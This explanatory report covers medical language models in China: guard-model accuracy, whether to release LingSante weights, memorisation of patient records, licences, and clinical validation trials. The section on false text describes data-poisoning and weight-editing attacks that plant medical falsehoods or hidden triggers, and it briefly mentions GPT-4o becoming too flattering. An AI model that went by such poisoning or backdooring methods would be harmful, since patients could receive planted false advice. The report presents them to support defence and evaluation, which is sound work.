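The score is F1, which combines two properties of a guard. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of unsafe answers that it flags:

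$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On this balanced set, guessing at random would score about 50%. These are the averages over the 11 subsets for three sizes of model:

| | 4 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 76.3% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| After stage one | 81.7% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| After stage two | 82.3% | 82.4% | 87.4% |

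The largest version beat every general model in the comparison, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 84.8%. Llama-Guard-3-8B scored only 53.8% on the eight text-only subsets. The experts' data raised the largest model's score after stage one from 81.3% to 84.7%.

These averages hide poor results on drug safety. The 27-billion-weight guard scored above 91% on all the ethics and compliance subsets, but only 59.1% on drug interactions and 63.1% on drugs unsuitable for the patient's condition. No model in the comparison exceeded 61% on interactions or 67% on unsuitable drugs. Models also often failed at choosing medicines in TeleMedBench, the test of whole consultations, so the guard is least reliable where medical models often go wrong.

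Part of the difficulty is that the two examples in each pair share the same conversation and differ only in the drug. The team also labelled every recorded interaction in its training data as unsafe, even minor ones that a doctor might accept. A hospital would probably do better to check drug combinations against a conventional interaction database. The team built its training examples from the same kind of recorded interactions, and an ordinary program can look these up instead of predicting them.

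On a second test made from chains of medical reasoning, all three guards beat the Qwen3.5 models they were built from. The largest scored 84.4%, compared with 72.8% for its base model, but it did 12 points worse than that model on questions based on research abstracts. Li, Tian and colleagues warn that good results on their tests do not show that a model will be equally reliable for other patients or uses. Their public benchmark package does not include the guard's weights or training data.

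### When unsafe answers are rare

A benchmark that is half unsafe gives a poor picture of daily work. Suppose a service sends out 10,000 answers, of which 1% are unsafe, and a guard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly lets through. These are assumed figures, not measurements of LingSante MedGuard:

| | Flagged | Let through |
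|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe answers | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 safe answers | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct. The same guard would have an F1 of 92% on a balanced benchmark and 26% here, although it tells safe answers from unsafe ones equally well in both cases.

It could still be worth using. About 0.1% of the answers that get through are unsafe, compared with 1% of all answers. Clinicians need to read 585 answers instead of 10,000, which at two minutes each takes about 20 hours instead of 333. But reviewers who find nothing wrong in 85% of the flagged answers may start to approve them without reading carefully.

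Real figures can be much worse. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* used general models to sort messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Flagging a message when either of two models flagged it gave a sensitivity of 29.7% and a specificity of 86.9%. If 1% of 10,000 answers were unsafe, a guard with those figures would catch 30 of the unsafe answers, miss 70 and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Sorting incoming messages is a different task from checking answers, so a medical guard may do far better.

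The same study shows why adding a second guard may not help. Claude Opus 4.7 had already flagged almost every message that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged, so using both caught hardly more than Claude alone. Requiring both to flag a message cut false alarms sharply, but sensitivity fell to 1.8%.

Better data and training make unsafe answers rarer, which lowers the share of a guard's flags that are correct. If 10% of the answers were unsafe, two thirds of the flags from the guard in the example would be correct. A team should therefore estimate how often its finished model gives unsafe answers to ordinary patients' questions before it decides how many clinicians it needs to review flagged answers.

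Li, Tian and colleagues propose sending a flagged answer back to the medical model with the guard's reason and the location of the problem, so that the model can revise it. That could save clinicians' time, but a false alarm might make a good answer vaguer. The guard also protects only the service that runs it, because anyone who downloads the medical model's weights can use the model without a guard.

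## Deciding whether to release the weights

A hospital that keeps its medical model on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the hospital publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to copies other people have downloaded. But publishing also gives other hospitals a model they can run themselves, and researchers one they can test. Ant Group, for example, published two of its LingSante-3.1 models in November 2026.

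### What Ant Group published

inclusionAI, Ant's research lab, built the larger model, LingSante-3.1-flash, from its own general model, Ling-3.1-flash. According to the model card, only 25 billion of the 560 billion weights are active for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. According to Local Model Watch's *医療特化MoEモデル「LingSante-3.1-flash-MXFP4」公開。SGLangで動作* (2026), most layers contain 512 blocks of weights, the "experts", and a small component picks eight of them for each token. One further block works on every token. The model therefore needs about as much computation per token as one with 25 billion weights, but all 560 billion have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

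At one byte per weight, that is 560 gigabytes. The reference setup uses eight of Nvidia's H200 processors or four of its newer GB300s, according to Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026). Ant also published a compressed version that stores most weights in 4 bits, plus an 8-bit scale for every group of 32:

$$560 \text{ billion} \times \left(4 + \tfrac{8}{32}\right) \text{ bits} \approx 300 \text{ gigabytes}$$

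The true figure is a little higher because some parts keep more precision. Ant recommends four processors for this version. The compression rounds the weights, with no further training to correct the errors this introduces, and Ant warns in the model card that rounding can change the model's text, reasoning and choice of tools. The published scores are for the uncompressed model, so a hospital that runs the compressed version has no test results for it until it produces its own.

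Le Fil IA reports these scores for the uncompressed model:

| Test | LingSante-3.1-flash | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 65.72 | GPT-6 Astra 64.18, Claude Opus 5.5 61.19 |
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 94.50 | 97.33 (best competitor) |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 56.09 | Gemini 4 Argon 73.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 26.5 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro 67.2 |

The lead on HealthBench Professional is 1.5 points. The gap on MedQA is also only a few points, but LingSante got about twice as many questions wrong as its competitor (5.5% against 2.7%). On the overall index of InclusionMed, a medical testing platform, LingSante came fifth of 23 entries, behind four closed models. That supports the claim Yicai reported, that it ranks first among open models. Faisal reported a bolder claim, that the model is second only to GPT-6 Astra. This isn't true of the index, though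 Ant may have meant a narrower group of tests.

Ant also claims that LingSante has the best safety test results of any open model. The table doesn't compare LingSante with its base model, Ling-3.1-flash, so it doesn't show whether medical training weakened refusals.

### What other people gain

One reason to release the weights is privacy. 康 (2026), in *螞蟻集團推醫療 AI 開放權重模型 鎖定逾 150 種疾病風險預測*, points out that an institution can run open weights on a closed server, so that sensitive records don't leak out. Hospitals get this benefit only if they run the model themselves. Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, also lists a hosted version, and a hospital that used it would be sending its records to an outside server.

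Releasing the weights lets researchers test the model for themselves. Li, Sun and colleagues could compare UltraMedical and Aloe-Beta with the Llama model both were fine-tuned from because all three were available to download, and another team can repeat the test on the same files. Independent testing of LingSante has barely begun. At the time of its release, Faisal found only one outside score, 23.3% on a test of medical reasoning over long documents by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

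Free weights help poorer institutions less than they might seem to, because the hardware is expensive. Eight H200s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ant aims its second model, LingSante-3.1-air-VL, at individuals and smaller institutions. It reads images as well as text, and only 5.5 billion of its 124 billion weights are active for each token. But it still needs over 120 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, far more than a gaming card holds. A small clinic would need something like *ClinFusion-8B*, which its developers recommend for institutions with limited computing budgets. Its 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. But small open models were among the less safe ones in Nakao and Takemoto's tests, so the clinics that benefit most from the low price may get the weakest protection.

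### What the developer gives up

Once the weights are released, the developer can't recall a faulty version. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable, it could restore the previous version for everyone within days because it hosted the model itself. If Ant discovered that LingSante gave a wrong dose for a children's medicine, it could publish a corrected file and a warning, but hospitals that had already downloaded the old file would keep using it until someone there noticed.

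The developer also sees no record of harm. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million consultations. Ant's health app, Afu, handles nearly 20 million a day, so the error would occur about 20 times a day and the company might spot the pattern. A clinic with 200 consultations a day would get one such answer about every 14 years. Five thousand of these clinics would produce one a day between them, but each would see it as an isolated mistake, if it noticed at all.

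Other people can train away the model's safeguards, deliberately or by accident, and can run it without a guard such as LingSante MedGuard. But someone who wants help poisoning a person can already download a general model without safeguards, so a medical model adds danger only to the extent that it gives more or clearer information. For a model like HuaTuo, which scored below chance on a licensing exam, the added danger was probably close to zero, but it is harder to dismiss for a model that competes with GPT-6 Astra.

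Warnings may also get lost. The user olka-fi reprinted the original model card in full when publishing *Ling-3.0-flash-NVFP4*, a compressed copy of an earlier general model from Ant. This was good practice but voluntary. HuaTuo's own developers left their warnings off the page where people download the adapter.

Yesil (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models*, concludes that open weights cut software costs but shift the full burden of safety, liability and clinical validation to local providers. This may overstate their liability, which courts could still divide differently. The claim is nearly right about safety, since only the local provider can see what the model tells its patients.

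### Patients' words in the weights

A language model can memorise parts of its training text word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with the model, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised and compared them with the training data. They found that 604 were copies, of which 46 named people in non-news text and 32 contained contact details. Some of the copied passages had appeared in only one training document.

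Medical training seems to make this worse. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined models after continued pretraining on medical text and after fine-tuning, including on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. It found memorisation in every case, at higher rates than earlier studies reported for general models. Up to 87% of what a model memorised during continued pretraining remained after fine-tuning on a new task. A team that pretrains on hospital records therefore can't count on later fine-tuning to erase them.

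Much of what a medical model memorises is harmless or useful, such as the wording of a guideline. Patients' details can also be hard to extract. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues put invented names into intensive-care notes and trained BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on them. Simple methods could not reliably link the names to the patients' conditions. But the researchers warned that stronger methods might succeed, and today's models are hundreds of times larger. Larger models memorise more, as do models trained repeatedly on the same passage.

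A hospital can test for memorisation before it publishes anything. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues proposed adding an invented secret to the training data and measuring how strongly the finished model prefers it to the alternatives:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets, and the rank is the position of the real one when the model orders them by probability. Suppose the hospital invents a patient with a six-digit record number, which gives a million possibilities. If the model ranks the right number first, the exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20. If it ranks the number 500,000th, the exposure is 1, which is typical of a model that has learned nothing about it. A high exposure is a clear warning, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety, because a real patient's story may appear in several notes, while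 the invented patient's appears in only one.

This test matters more if the weights will be published. The operator of a hosted service can block answers that contain record numbers and cut off a user who sends thousands of odd requests. Someone with the weights can try to extract records as often as they like, unobserved. Withholding the private records themselves, as Hua and colleagues did with Lingdan-V2, doesn't show that a model trained on them won't repeat them.

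### A little false text

People can also put falsehoods into training data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured how little false text it takes to corrupt a model. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have trained on, with false medical articles written by a language model. They then trained models from scratch on the clean and altered versions, and clinicians judged the models' answers without knowing which version each model was trained on.

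In one experiment, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The amount of harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. The false text came to about 2,000 articles and cost 5 US dollars to generate. In an experiment with a much larger share of false text, the models also gave more harmful answers about medical subjects the false articles did not cover.

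The altered models scored as well as the clean ones on the usual medical exams, including MedQA. A model can pick the right option in an exam and still make false claims when it writes freely, so a developer who checks a model only with exams before release would have no reason to withhold it. Improving the prompts, looking up information in reliable sources and fine-tuning further did not solve the problem.

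Checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph did help. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. However, a filter that used CMeKG as its graph might accept the claim that metformin treats tuberculosis.

A later experiment suggests that the number of false documents may matter more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For that model, the planted text was only 0.00016% of the total. Producing gibberish is much simpler to learn than a false belief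 about vaccines, so the result may not carry over to medicine. If it does, training on more clean text will not make the false documents less effective.

A single pair in HuaTuo's training set of about 8,000 is 0.0125% of the data, more than ten times the share in the vaccine experiment. The shares aren't directly comparable, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has plenty of correct knowledge. But people could read all 8,000 pairs, while the LingSante training data are surely too large for that.

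Poisoned pretraining data can affect closed models too, since they learn from the same web, but releasing the weights adds the risk of altered copies. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) showed, in tests with 1,025 false statements, that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could plant a chosen medical falsehood while its results on other medical tasks stayed the same. Someone could publish such a copy under a name close to the original's. A hospital can protect itself by downloading only from the developer's own page and comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match proves that the file is the developer's, but not that the training data were clean.

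### What the licence and the card can enforce

Meta released the first LLaMA under a non-commercial research licence and granted access case by case. Within weeks, somebody had leaked the weights online. The licence still had some effect, because a company that built a product on the leaked weights would have risked a lawsuit. Meta's licence also limited HuaTuo, because its adapter does nothing without LLaMA's weights. The permissive licence on the adapter's download page did not give anyone the right to sell a service that used both.

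LingSante carries the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. According to Toolome, a company may change the model and sell it inside a closed product as long as it keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also excludes any warranty and, as far as the law allows, any liability of the developer. It has no clause about medicine, so a company that copies the model must include the disclaimer that protects Ant from claims but can leave out the warning to doctors about prescriptions.

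Ant gives that warning in the model card, where it states that LingSante-3.1-flash is for research and evaluation, is not a medical device, and must not serve as an independent basis for diagnosis, prescriptions or treatment. Local Model Watch lists further limits from the card for the compressed version. Results on benchmarks and in simulations do not demonstrate clinical effectiveness, performance may vary with specialty, language and patient group, and a long context window doesn't guarantee that the model will find every relevant fact in a record. These cautions are useful, and far more than HuaTuo's card contains. LingSante's card does allow medical question answering if qualified people review the results.

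A user who reads "Not a medical device" learns that the developer does not offer the model as an approved product, but not how often the model is wrong, or about what. The notice for the previous model, in inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*, is more practical because it calls for qualified human review, independent verification and compliance with health and privacy rules wherever the stakes are high.

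The statement binds hardly anyone, because people who download the file accept the MIT licence, which permits any use, and Local Model Watch found no further terms. A court might treat the card as fair warning and put more of the blame on a hospital that ignored it, but only after harm had occurred.

Regulators don't simply accept a developer's label either. Guidance that China's drug regulator issued in 2021 treats AI software as a medical device if its core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that works with patients' descriptions of their complaints generally doesn't count. So a text chatbot could accurately be labeled "not a medical device" in China and still give a patient fatal advice. The model card for inclusionAI's smaller model, *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, lists medical imaging reports and the recognition of skin diseases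 among its main uses, but describes it as a research model and not a medical device. A hospital that used it to read X-rays would probably need approval despite that label.

The research label also seems inconsistent with Ant's use of the larger model in Afu, an app with 150 million users, according to Faisal. Ant may add guards, searches and other checks in the app that the downloaded file lacks. In that case the label is fair to people who download the file, but the app's record isn't evidence that their copy is safe. If the app adds few such checks, Ant is letting the public rely on a model that it tells professionals not to rely on.

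### Ways to release less

Developers can make a model available with restrictions, through a gated release or a hosted service. In a gated release, people have to identify themselves and accept conditions before they can download the weights. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and people can only send questions to the model.

| | Open download | Gated download | Hosted service |
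|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's records stay inside | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer can warn users of a fault | Only publicly | Yes, those who registered | Yes |
| Developer can withdraw a faulty version | No | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can repeat a test on the same version | Yes | Yes, if admitted | Only while it stays online |

*Netra-Med-V3-7B*, a model for medical images built on one from Zhejiang University, was trained partly on chest X-rays that researchers may use only after registering and signing an agreement. Anyone who wants the model's weights must confirm that they will do non-commercial research, will not use the model in patient care, and will not try to identify anyone from its output. Users explicitly accept these conditions, unlike the notice on LingSante's card. But they only have to promise, and the LLaMA leak shows that restricting access can do little once one person passes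 the file on.

A staged release starts with the most restricted form of access and opens up later. Ant did something like this with Ling-3.0-flash-Sante. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, lists it as a hosted service from 4 September 2026, with the weights withheld. Ant published the weights under the MIT licence in October. During a month of hosted use, a developer has time to find common faults and can still correct them for every user. There is no public information on whether Ant used the month this way.

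Ant is releasing the LingSante-3.1 family in phases. Faisal reported that the two main models came first, and that the models for disease risk and safety checks would follow. That order is convenient for a launch, but the first hospitals to download the main models had to find their own safety model. Releasing the safety model first, or at the same time, would have taken Ant little extra effort.

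A hospital that relies on a hosted model can lose access to it. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. According to its listing *Ling 3.0 Flash Sante*, no provider has offered the free hosted version of that model since 13 November 2026. A clinic that relied on that version for record-keeping would have had to find a replacement, while one that had downloaded the weights could carry on.

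The right choice depends most on the training data. If a team has fine-tuned an open general model only on textbooks and generated questions, publishing the weights adds little danger and lets others find the model's mistakes. If it has trained on patients' records, it should test what the model has memorised before releasing the weights, and at least restrict who can download them. A team that is unsure can begin with a hosted version and publish the weights later.

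## Validating a model before and during clinical use

Clinical validation tests whether a model is safe for a particular job, with the patients and staff who will use it. A hospital that downloads an open medical model may know how it did on other people's tests, but those results don't replace clinical validation. The evidence needed also depends on the job. A model that drafts notes for a doctor to correct needs different evidence from one that gives advice directly to parents.

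### Announced and actual uses

Chinese hospitals have often announced a model well before their doctors relied on it. By February 2025, close to 100 had said they would use AI models, including DeepSeek's, according to a media tally in an article kept by the AI Incident Database. Among China's top 100 hospitals, the first installed DeepSeek on 10 February 2025, and 37 had it within a month. But China Daily reports that some doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital were reluctant to use the hospital's own model, Med-Go, because it could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond.

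The clearest figures are for drafting records. West China Hospital in Chengdu told China Daily that its model wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record. These are the hospital's own numbers, and they don't show how many drafts contained mistakes.

Models can also check records that people have written. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in a test set. This is one of the safer uses, because a missed error leaves the report no worse, unless radiologists start checking their own work less carefully.

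Med-Go supports doctors' decisions by looking up a patient's history during a consultation and offering suggestions in complicated cases. The hospital team and local government say it has spread to 46 community health centres in Shanghai and more than 30 large hospitals elsewhere. If Med-Go and the doctor disagree, the doctor decides. Models also take histories before appointments and help direct patients, a use researchers have tested in a large trial. Advice to the public involves by far the most conversations, and in most of them nobody checks the answer before the patient reads it.

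### A model for staff and an app for everyone

The First Affiliated Hospital of Xiamen University launched a model called 壹问 (Yiwen) on 22 September 2026. It runs on Chinese-made processors inside the hospital and combines a general medical model with smaller specialty models and a layer that checks answers against evidence and rules. The hospital's president told 卢 that the model turns a few key words typed by staff into a structured record for a doctor to review. Other listed uses include checking records, pointing out possible lesions on scans and following up patients. 卢's report includes no test results for any of these uses.

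Since only staff see Yiwen's output, the hospital has to test the doctor and the model together. Suppose 2% of drafts leave out a drug allergy. If doctors catch 90% of these omissions, 0.2% of signed records still have one. If months of good drafts make doctors careless and they catch only half, the figure rises fivefold to 1%, even though the model hasn't changed. A hospital can measure how many omissions doctors catch by comparing a sample of drafts with the signed versions and the original conversations.

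Ant Group's Afu is at the other extreme, with 150 million users and, as Faisal reports, nearly 20 million consultations a day. When the app was still called AQ, SpaceDaily reported Ant's position that it does not diagnose or replace doctors, but the same report describes an "AI Clinic" that imitates a face-to-face consultation by asking follow-up questions. In November 2026, Ant added video calls. 凤凰网's *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病* (2026) reports that a user can show Afu a minor complaint and bring in a human doctor online. Yicai Global's *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* (2026) reports that when its reporters tried the feature with a skin problem, Afu asked for more details while viewing the skin. Ant says the suggestions are for reference, but a user who gets a calm, specific answer may well treat it as a diagnosis.

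Testing only the model would make such an app look better than it is. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study with 1,298 participants, found that people using a language model assessed ten medical scenarios less well than the model did alone. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or misread a good answer. So Ant would need to study real users, including whether those with urgent symptoms went to hospital and what happened to those who stayed at home. Ant can't learn this from the app's conversations, because a patient who gets worse may stop writing.

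Ant also has a commercial interest in where users go next. According to a commentary on a BMJ blog, Afu shows public hospitals alongside pharmacy and insurance services linked to Ant or Alibaba, without labeling advertisements. Users therefore can't easily tell a medical recommendation from a commercial one. A validation study could check Afu's referrals by having independent doctors read a sample of conversations and judge where each user should have been sent.

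### Five steps, and when to stop

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an open model to draft admission notes from recorded conversations.

The team writes down who will read the drafts and what could go badly wrong. The worst case might be a note that omits the blood thinner warfarin, so that a surgeon operates on a patient who will bleed heavily. The team should set a limit for such errors before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved. If no one has time to check the drafts, or the hospital cannot detect the harm, the project should stop at this stage.

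To test a model on local past cases, a hospital has it draft notes for patients whose treatment is over, and clinicians compare the notes with what was known at the time. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this type on 200 critically ill adults in Guangzhou. The study included every eligible patient in order of admission, which prevents a team from choosing cases that suit the model. A hospital must also leave out any records it used for fine-tuning. Real records are still unusual in this research. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine, of which only 5% used real patient data. The team should stop if the model exceeds the error limit, or if it performs poorly for one group of patients, such as those who speak a local dialect,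 even when its average result is good.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the model drafts notes for current patients but the staff treating them don't see the drafts. This reveals problems that don't show up in tidy old records, such as background noise, late laboratory results and answers that take 40 seconds. If a draft flags a dangerous drug combination that the doctor has missed, the researchers have an ethical duty to act, so they need a way to alert the ward. The team should go back a step if the model does clearly worse than it did on past cases.

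A hospital should run a prospective trial in which staff use the model with some randomly chosen patients and not with others. If the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply what they learn from the model to everyone, which makes its effect harder to measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a Kenyan trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning staff instead of patients. An independent committee should review the results during the trial and stop it if serious harm is more common with the model. If the model turns out to be safe but useless, the hospital should drop it, since checking its drafts takes time.

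*The hospital should monitor the model and retest it after every change.* A downloaded model does not change on its own, but the hospital may edit the instructions, update the drug list, compress the weights or add a guard model, and each of these can alter the drafts. The team should keep a fixed set of past cases, add recent ones, and compare the old and new versions case by case. If an update corrects 30 errors and introduces 10, the average improves, but someone still has to read the 10 new errors. After a serious error, the hospital should go back to the previous version or stop using a model until it knows the cause.

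A tool that reformats a reference list does not need the full sequence. For an app that advises the public, the later steps matter most and are also the hardest to do.

### What no errors in 300 cases can show

Imagine that a team reviews 300 cases and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be higher than zero, because a rare error may not turn up in 300 tries. If each case has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

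$$(1-p)^n$$

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a model that makes a serious error in one case in a hundred would pass this test about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the cut-off, and setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a simple approximation:

$$p_{max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open. It comes to 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

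These limits mean different things in services of different sizes:

| Service | At a rate of 1% | At a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with 200 consultations a day | 2 serious errors a day | 1 every five days |
| Hospital drafting 1.1 million records a year | 11,000 a year | 1,100 a year |
| App with 20 million consultations a day | 200,000 a day | 20,000 a day |

The figures are upper limits, not estimates of how often any real system fails. But even if a model makes no serious errors in a test of 3,000 cases, which would be a large study for this field, the result can't rule out 20,000 serious errors a day in an app as busy as Afu.

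To show that its rate of serious errors is below one in a million, Ant would need three million consultations without one. Afu handles that many in under four hours. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one doctor's working time. A large service therefore can't establish a rate that low by reviewing random conversations before launch. It can start with a small share of users, have clinicians read the riskiest conversations (such as those about chest pain, pregnancy or infants), and keep looking for harm afterwards.

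The formula is also valid only if the reviewers notice every error and the test cases resemble later ones. If the reviewers notice only half the errors, the limit for 300 cases doubles to 2%. If only 10 of the 300 patients were pregnant, the error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 26%. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the overall limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Studies with real patients

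Three Chinese studies stand out for their size or design. In *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested DeepDR-LLM, which combines a language model with a program that reads photographs of the retina. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes Wu and colleagues' trial of EyeFM, an assistant for eye doctors.

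| System | Language model | Design | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDR-LLM | LLaMA, fine-tuned | Two groups, not randomised, 769 patients | 78% v 58% saw an eye specialist within two weeks of referral |
| EyeFM | Open models, trained further | Randomised, 668 patients, 16 ophthalmologists | 92.2% v 75.4% correct diagnoses |
| PreA | GPT-4o mini, closed, not fine-tuned | Randomised, 2,069 patients, 111 specialists | Consultations of 3.14 v 4.41 minutes |

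DeepDR-LLM is the model most similar to HuaTuo that researchers have tried in a clinic. Li, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 371,763 real recommendations for managing diabetes, about 45 times as many examples as HuaTuo had. They compared its advice with that of family doctors on 100 past cases. In Chinese, assessors gave 88% of the model's recommendations a low likelihood of harm, compared with 60% of the doctors'. In English, the figures were 57% and 55%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's safety result in one language holds for the same model in another.

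In the clinic, 112 of 144 patients with serious eye disease followed the referral within two weeks when their doctor had the system's help, compared with 90 of 154 without it. Newly diagnosed patients also reported eating better and taking their medicine more reliably. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because patients were not randomly assigned to groups, the same doctors treated both groups, and the study lasted only four weeks. Much of what patients reported about their habits cannot be verified. Li, Guan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their study a proof of concept. The study also tested the language model and the retina program together, so the retina program may account for some of the improvement.

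The EyeFM trial is stronger because it was randomised and double-masked, and because a correct diagnosis matters directly to a patient. It also tested a system built by further training open models, since EyeFM's published code starts from LLaMA-7B, which is HuaTuo's base model, and LLaVA, a related model that processes images. But EyeFM mainly interprets pictures of the eye, so the result is of little use for judging a chatbot that answers questions on any disease. All patients attended one screening centre, and with only eight ophthalmologists in each group, a few unusually good ones could have shifted the result. Ashraf and colleagues add that the trial did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

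The trial of PreA is the best test of a system that talks to patients. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with a helper or go straight to the specialist. Those who used it alone spent about three and a half minutes with it on their phones. PreA then wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations were 1.27 minutes shorter. Doctors took about 11 seconds longer to read this report than the usual one, so the net saving was just over a minute.

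In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that part of the work has moved from the doctor to the patient, and that a shorter visit is not necessarily better when visits are already so short. Doctors rated PreA's reports much more useful than the usual ones, but those contained only the patient's age and sex. Most importantly, the trial had no safety endpoint, and the team did not count adverse events or compare the diagnoses with an independent standard.

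Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases, and across history, diagnosis and tests, the two disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7%. Most of the remaining cases had no notes to compare. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the doctors had read PreA's report before writing their notes. A statistical test detected no difference between their notes and those of doctors without PreA, which suggests that they were not simply copying, but Basu rightly calls this weaker evidence than watching which suggestions doctors accepted or rejected.

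Before the trial, the team also fine-tuned a copy of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics and tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. The fine-tuned copy's average score for diagnosis was 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the original. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, suggested no tests in 39%, and took on the doctors' brusque tone. HuatuoGPT's developers had seen something similar when they trained only on real doctors' short replies. This is a warning against training on unedited local conversations, not against fine-tuning in general, because the dataset was small and training on it overrode the team's carefully written instructions. DeepDR-LLM, by contrast, improved after training on local recommendations.

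No large published trial has tested HuatuoGPT, Baichuan's open models or LingSante as a general adviser to Chinese patients. The wider evidence is also thin. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related randomised trial of a chatbot meant for use at home. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, at a single hospital, of a chatbot that teaches patients about osteoporosis. For digestive diseases, *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) reports only 14 randomised trials worldwide, four of them published. Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled studies of clinicians working with models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026). They found the evidence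 preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommended trials that prioritise safety and errors.

### Too fast, too soon?

Writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in spring 2025, a group of researchers in China criticised the rush to install DeepSeek in hospitals. At least 300 hospitals had begun using it for diagnosis and decision support by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025). The researchers warned that DeepSeek's plausible but false answers could put patients at substantial risk, and they also raised privacy concerns. Wong Tien-yin, a member of the group and an ophthalmologist at Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor such a model in a healthcare setting.

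Wong, who also helped to lead the DeepDR-LLM study, objected to skipping steps, not to using these models in medicine. DeepSeek-R1 was in use in 300 hospitals within ten weeks of its release in January 2025, which is too little time for a local test, a silent run and a trial.

Supporters of rapid adoption stress the benefits to hospitals. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a favourable comment published at about the same time, credits DeepSeek's systems with making patient follow-up 40 times more efficient. It was not written as a reply to the criticism and doesn't answer it, because more efficient follow-up can still give some patients wrong advice.

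Duan Tao, who heads East Hospital's medical AI centre, made a better argument when he told China Daily that doctors made mistakes before AI too. Doctors can also be out of date. In the article kept by the AI Incident Database, one doctor told a reporter that he or she was furious when a patient used DeepSeek to question a treatment, but then looked it up and found that the guidance had changed and the patient was right. So a model shouldn't have to be perfect, only safer than current care. But a hospital can make that argument only if it has measured how often its doctors make mistakes without the model, and few have published such figures.

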